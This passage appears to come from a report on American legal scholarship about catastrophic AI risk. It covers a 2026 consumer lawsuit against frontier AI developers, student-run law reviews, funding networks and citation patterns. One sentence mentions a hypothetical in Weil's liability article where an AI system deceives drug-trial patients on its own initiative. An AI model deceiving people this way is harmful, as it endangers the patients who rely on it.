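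Anyone who accepts this forecast can't reject the extinction forecast merely because it is speculative, though they can reasonably think it less probable. The stakes also differ, because a country can rebuild its courts or its press, even if it takes generations, but nobody would be left to recover from extinction. That is a reason to act on weaker evidence when the danger is extinction, as Arbel and colleagues argue, but it doesn't determine how much weaker the evidence can be.

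### A consumer lawsuit against frontier AI

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's report *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's consumer-protection laws against unfair business practices, and it cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Many scholars of consumer protection consider that danger a distraction.

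Hartzog and colleagues give some support to the nonprofits' use of consumer protection law. They praise its flexibility, noting that the standards the Federal Trade Commission developed for older kinds of misconduct are now used against weak data security. But they are mostly thinking of companies that exploit their own customers. The nonprofits' theory would stretch "unfair" to cover a danger to everybody, including people who have never used a chatbot. The order the nonprofits want would also go further than the proposals in the table. Arbel and colleagues would ban some especially dangerous kinds of AI and require approval for others, and Hartzog and colleagues explicitly reject a reflexive ban on all AI.

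The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which California's unfair competition law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by showing that it spent resources responding to the practice. The nonprofits may be able to use that ruling, but they would still have to persuade a judge that developing frontier models is unfair.

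As in the negligence cases Weil has in mind, the leaders' warnings help show that the companies foresaw a danger, but they are weaker evidence of how large that danger is. The companies could reply that they were talking about future systems, or that they issued the warnings so that everyone would take more care. Saying that they had exaggerated would be riskier, because they have asked governments to take the same warnings seriously.

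## How have law reviews treated this work, and who cites it?

American law reviews have accepted all five catastrophic-risk proposals, although Weil's won't appear until 2027. In most academic fields, publication in a leading journal means a few experts read the work and thought it sound. American law reviews choose articles differently, so acceptance by one is much weaker evidence of what established scholars think.

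### How students choose articles

Law students run most of these journals, including the two most prestigious, the *Harvard Law Review* and the *Yale Law Journal*. They pick the articles, edit them and check the footnotes. An author can send one draft to dozens of journals at once. If one makes an offer, the author usually tells more prestigious journals and asks them to decide quickly. Where an article ends up therefore depends partly on timing and luck.

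In a 2025 interview with Filan, Salib, a former law review editor, explained how student editors select articles. Filan, who was used to machine-learning conferences where senior researchers make the final decisions, found the system hard to believe. Several dozen students may read and discuss a draft. As Salib understood it, about 60 members of the *Harvard Law Review* vote together on the articles that reach the last stage. Editors don't formally specialise by subject, but one who knows game theory, for example, can advise the others.

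Salib accepted the usual criticism that student editors know the literature less well than professors do and are less able to judge what is original or persuasive. In reviewing the catastrophic-risk proposals, a careful student could check the arithmetic in Salib and Goldstein's game, or notice that the punitive damages Weil proposes conflict with Supreme Court decisions. But the student would be less likely to know that Sharkey had been writing since 2003 about who should receive punitive damages.

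Even so, Salib weakly prefers student editing to peer review. He thinks expert reviewers push writers towards narrow questions and may turn down an unfashionable idea because they already disagree with it. The article on AI rights may have benefited from student editing, since a peer-reviewed journal could have sent it to someone like Pasquale, who had rejected rights for robots outright.

Salib took the *Virginia Law Review*'s acceptance of the article as good news about law students' interest in such questions, and it is evidence of little more than that.

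### Where the articles appeared

The table gives the five proposals and Ramakrishnan's article on negligence, which takes catastrophic risk seriously but argues against Weil's solution.

| Article | Law review | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Arbel, Tokson and Lin, systemic regulation | *Arizona State Law Journal* | 2024 |
| Kolt, algorithmic black swans | *Washington University Law Review* | 2024 |
| O'Keefe and colleagues, law-following AI | *Fordham Law Review* | 2025 |
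| Salib and Goldstein, AI rights | *Virginia Law Review* | 2026 |
| Ramakrishnan, negligence | *Yale Journal on Regulation* | 2026 |
| Weil, strict liability and punitive damages | *Oregon Law Review* | due 2027 |

Weil's article has taken the longest to publish. The first draft is dated 13 January 2024, about three years before the final version is due to appear. The title has changed since then, but both titles belong to the same entry on SSRN, a website where law professors post drafts. AXRP linked to that entry under the old title in 2024, and Ramakrishnan cites it under the new one.

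The proposal for AI rights appeared in Virginia's law review, which is more prestigious than Oregon's, where Weil's liability plan appeared. But the published responses don't show that AI rights have persuaded more experts. Ramakrishnan, a tort scholar, argues in detail against the kind of liability Weil wants, while the best evidence of law professors' interest in AI rights is Salib's own account of his workshops.

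The Yale placement is weaker evidence of outside interest than an offer from another school's students would have been, because the *Yale Journal on Regulation* is a student journal at Yale Law School, where Ramakrishnan teaches. Law reviews often publish work by their own school's professors, and a good journal elsewhere might well have accepted the article.

The *Washington University Law Review* published Kolt's article, then Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), on whether the First Amendment covers what AI systems produce. In 2025 it published Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, which proposes licensing, training and malpractice standards for AI engineers. All three writers belong to the same small network of scholars. Student boards usually change every year, so the interest in their work probably came from more than one group of editors.

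Articles about catastrophe now appear in some of the same journals as ordinary work on AI liability. In 2019 the *Virginia Law Review* published Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin's proposal for a new system of liability for automated vehicles. But there are only half a dozen articles on catastrophe, while Salib spoke of "a whole mountain of law review articles" on whether AI will be biased.

Salib told Filan that, to a first approximation, nobody reads law review articles, "not even law professors". He compared them to a long nonfiction book whose argument people know without reading every page, and said readers go to the chapter that addresses their doubt to see whether the answer is any good.

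Salib still thinks the articles can change the law, and his main example is a note that Lina Khan published in the *Yale Law Journal* as a law student. Khan argued that the sheer size of a company can be harmful. The idea caught on among progressives, and President Biden later made her chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Salib hopes the idea of AI rights will similarly be available when policymakers decide they must do something about AGI. He expects them to consider two alternatives, a ban and a law requiring companies to keep their systems under the tightest possible control.

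This theory of influence requires somebody in government to find the idea credible, whether or not most law professors agree with it. That is harder if the scholars whom officials usually consult think the idea absurd. Salib said much the same about existential risk in general, regretting that influential people might think those who worry about it are crazy.

### A workshop and a list of questions

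In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which had published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI a few months earlier. Salib, who was advising the center, helped organise the meeting. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the participants agreed on and what they thought legal scholars should study next.

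The participants agreed that AI would have large effects on society and could cause large-scale harm, and that lawyers had something particular to offer in preventing it, partly because they already know a version of the alignment problem. When one person acts on behalf of another, as an estate agent does for a seller, the two may want different things, and the seller can't watch everything the agent does. Much of contract and company law is meant to manage that problem.

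The group then listed 64 questions, ten of them general and the rest covering eleven areas of law, from tax to the law of war. One is whether the government would owe compensation if it shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, since the U.S. Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property. Others are whether AI agents should be able to make contracts and how liability could be designed to limit large-scale risks. Salib and Goldstein answer the contracts question in their article, and Weil answers the liability question in a draft that was already circulating.

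The list also includes some of the critics' own worries, such as how to stop companies from capturing their regulators and whether safety rules would keep new competitors out. Arbel, Copus and colleagues define AI safety broadly enough to cover threats to individual autonomy, and name manipulation and mass surveillance among the possible harms. They also credit legal scholars who had studied the ethical use of AI. So a privacy scholar could have joined the project without believing that AI might end humanity.

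Eight people signed the list, including Arbel and Tokson, who co-wrote the proposal for systemic regulation, and Kolt, Salib and Sharma. Three of the five catastrophic-risk proposals therefore have at least one author among the signers. The other signers are Ryan Copus, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein.

Arbel, Frazier and Salib also run the Center for Law and AI Risk, which the list describes as newly formed. Scholars can present drafts there and meet others interested in the subject. The Center for AI Safety offered to help legal scholars whose research needed technical resources, such as computing power.

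Salib's career shows why such a group might be useful. He said that when he was looking for his first academic job, nobody could apply as a scholar of law and AI. A candidate had to be, for instance, a specialist in civil procedure with one paper about machine learning. He had the idea for AI rights early on and presented it at the Center for AI Safety. When he raised existential risk with other legal academics, they asked whether it was science fiction. He mostly left the AI rights idea alone until he had written most of what he needed for tenure, in more conventional areas.

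Arbel and Salib gave an introductory lunch talk for students at Harvard Law School on 22 September 2025, with time set aside for questions about careers in AI governance and safety, according to the school's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025). Students at such talks may later edit law reviews, but there is no evidence that any of them chose one of these articles.

The group can also easily publish shorter pieces on the website Lawfare. Its list of questions appeared there when Rozenshtein was research director and a senior editor and Frazier was a senior editor. Salib later became an editor too. Lawfare also published the exchange between Weil and van der Merwe and colleagues, and Tokson's defence of acting on uncertain risks. Publication there shows that the editors thought a piece worth reading, but some of them already shared the writers' concerns.

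### The symposium and the money

In late 2023, Arbel, Frazier and Salib sought funding for a symposium on AI safety at a top law review. A symposium is an issue, or part of one, on a single theme, often with a conference for the writers. They planned to use their connections to approach the editors of several reviews and then invite papers.

According to the plan, published on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, success at a top law review would give AI safety "a lot of credibility and prestige" among legal academics and make later efforts easier. The money would pay for the writers' flights and hotels. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, supported the grant. He thought legal academics were already very interested in the subject, but warned that a law review might not accept the proposal.

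If no law review wanted the symposium, the three professors could spend the money on another project, such as a prize competition, as long as it aimed to reduce existential risk by making AI safety more prominent in law. Manifund then told Salib that it could not pay because other year-end grants had used up the available money. Its refusal therefore doesn't show whether law reviews would have wanted the symposium.

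If the symposium had gone ahead, it would have been even weaker evidence of expert approval than an ordinary law review placement. The editors would have agreed to the subject before seeing most of the papers, and the people proposing it would have helped pay for the event. The plan's stated aims were to produce scholarship and to gain prestige for the field.

Larger sums went to the organisation now called the Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe and Winter, two of the scholars behind law-following AI, have worked. Researchers at Harvard founded it as the Legal Priorities Project to support legal research that reduces existential risk. The *Institute for Law and AI* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists about $1.6 million in grants as of July 2022, from donors who already considered existential risk a priority. The Future Fund gave nearly $1.2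 million of this, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $260,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $130,000.

Money from such donors affects which questions scholars study. Under the fallback in the symposium plan, an article arguing that catastrophic risk is negligible would have been hard to justify as a use of the grant. Funding also helps a small group become visible quickly, because its members have fellowships, workshops and colleagues who will read their drafts. In an earlier example, the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative charity, funded law and economics programmes at leading American law schools from the 1980s and helped make that approach much more common.

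The support also means that group members' endorsements of one another are not independent. Salib and Weil are both fellows of the Institute for Law & AI, and Salib advises the Center for AI Safety. If Salib cites Weil, Weil thanks Salib, and both speak at the same event, all three come from one network and are not separate endorsements.

None of this shows that an argument is wrong. Readers can test Salib and Goldstein's claim that trade would yield more than war by changing the numbers in their game, and the result doesn't depend on who paid for their travel. The record also doesn't suggest that donors bought anyone's opinion. Salib had the idea for AI rights before most of this support existed, and Frazier, who helped found the Center for Law and AI Risk, later argued against the state liability laws that Weil wanted.

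### What the footnotes show

American law review articles often have several hundred footnotes, so a single citation may mean very little. Legal writers use short signals to show why they are citing a work. "See, e.g." introduces one or more examples of what the sentence describes, while "but see" introduces a work that contradicts it. Neither signal means that the writer agrees with the cited work.

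Ramakrishnan cites Weil as an exception to a pattern of scholarship on narrow AI systems. One footnote lists work on systems such as self-driving cars by Geistfeld, Sharkey, Abraham and Rabin, among others. It then cites Weil and Renee Henson, another defender of strict liability, after "but see." Ramakrishnan thus credits both with addressing the newer systems.

A few notes later, Weil appears again in a list of scholars who would replace negligence, at least in large part, with some other rule. The list includes Henson, but also Abraham, Rabin and several others who wrote about AI liability years before anyone proposed using it against catastrophe. Ramakrishnan disagrees with all of them, and treats Weil as one more supporter of strict liability rather than as a representative of an eccentric movement. For a newcomer from climate law, being argued with on the same terms as Abraham and Rabin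 is a form of acceptance.

In the next note, Ramakrishnan names the few scholars who had taken negligence for AI seriously: Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, Bryan Choi, Abraham and Sharkey, and Sharma. Sharma had signed the list of open questions with Arbel and Salib, but Ramakrishnan cites Sharma here for an argument close to Choi's, that AI developers should meet a professional standard of care.

Salib and Goldstein also cite Sharma's article in a footnote, along with Weil's article and SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as examples of attempts to hold people accountable for misusing AI. They argue that law needs to go beyond such attempts, while Ramakrishnan cites Sharma's article as a contribution to negligence law.

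Salib and Goldstein cite Weil sympathetically but don't describe Weil's proposals very well, presenting them as a response to harm from the misuse of AI. Weil does cover misuse, but in the drug-trial example the system deceives patients on its own initiative.

Among legal scholars, Salib and Goldstein most clearly rely on Kolt. They cite Kolt's forthcoming article on AI agents for the claim that existing law has many shortcomings. They also cite several times a 2024 *Science* article on regulating advanced AI agents, which Kolt wrote with Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell.

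Salib and Goldstein cite much less technology and privacy law. Their first 252 footnotes cover the introduction, the game and the case for contract rights, where they explain what is wrong with current law and why AI rights would help. None of these notes cites Calo, Kaminski, Hartzog, Richards or Pasquale, or the tort scholars Sharkey and Geistfeld. Readers from technology law might reasonably feel they are not the article's intended audience.

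The article's notes do cite well-known legal scholarship on property, companies and economic incentives, including Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel on companies, Lior Strahilevitz on the right to destroy one's own property, and Steven Shavell on defendants who can't pay. Salib studied law at the University of Chicago, the home of law and economics. Salib and Goldstein also cite Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, which appeared in the *North Carolina Law Review* in 1992. The article is distant from one part of the mainstream, the scholars who have thought most about how companies use AI on people.

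Other proposals have closer ties to that literature. Arbel, Tokson and Lin cite several of its leading scholars, and Kolt cites Kaminski. Their subject makes these ties easier to form, because anyone who proposes to regulate AI has to explain what earlier scholars of AI regulation missed.

Mainstream scholars' citations of the proposals are harder to judge, partly because Calo's essay (2017) and Kaminski's article (2023) came out before most of the proposals were in print. Hartzog cited a newspaper report for the remark about "techno-doomers", which was a sensible source because the remark was about people who make AI, not legal scholars. Dickinson, who criticises the symposium in which Calo's essay appeared, would probably find the same fault in both mainstream technology law and the catastrophic-risk proposals.

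### Thanks and shared meetings

Acknowledgements show contact between scholars that doesn't appear in footnotes. Salib and Goldstein thank five people by name, along with the workshops where they presented. Ramakrishnan thanks 79 people, including Salib, O'Keefe and Hendrycks from the group concerned with catastrophe, and Geistfeld, Balkin, Zittrain and Lawrence Lessig from tort, constitutional and internet law. Ramakrishnan also presented the article to the faculties of Cardozo and Yale law schools.

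Few of those 79 people would agree with everything in the article, and some may have only answered a question. Still, the list shows that Ramakrishnan could discuss biological catastrophe with leading tort theorists and get suggestions in return. Ramakrishnan's position at Yale must have helped, and a scholar with a less prominent job might have had fewer replies.

The two groups also meet at general conferences on law and AI. The page for the annual *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* lists many people who appear to be participants. They include Arbel and Salib, as well as Rebecca Crootof, Nicholson Price, Michael Froomkin and Pauline Kim, who work on law and technology or on AI's effects in areas such as medicine and employment. An earlier version of the list also includes Frazier.

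The papers that won the Roundtable's prize suggest what its organisers value most. Crootof, Kaminski and Price won for 2022 with *Humans in the Loop*, on putting people in charge of automated decisions. Matthew Wansley won for 2023 with an article on the safety of automated driving, and Mark Bartholomew for 2024 with *A Right to Be Left Dead*. None of these is about catastrophe. But Ramakrishnan thanks Wansley, and Arbel and Salib have very likely heard the field's objections in person by taking part in the Roundtable.

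Conference lists and acknowledgements record only willing contact. A scholar who finds the subject ridiculous won't read a draft or be thanked for doing so. These records can show that the two groups have contact, but not how many people avoid it.

### Why a citation count would mislead

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the largest statistical study of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, maps co-authorship at machine-learning and language-processing conferences and doesn't cover law reviews. It finds that researchers on opposite sides of the divide are further apart in the wider co-author network.

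The same method would work badly for law. Salib told Filan that most law review articles have a single author, and few have more than three. A map of co-authors would show many isolated people, whatever they thought of one another. Citations and acknowledgements are better evidence.

But a simple count of citations would also be misleading. An index would show that Ramakrishnan cites Weil, but not that he does so once to credit the article and once to oppose it. A search for Weil's old title could miss citations that use the new one, and vice versa. The count would also include citations by other fellows of the Institute for Law & AI, which are weak evidence of how mainstream scholars have received the work. A more useful study would take every article that cites one of the five proposals, note whether its author had any tie to the organisations behind them, and read each footnote to see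 whether it supports the proposal, lists it as an example or disputes it.
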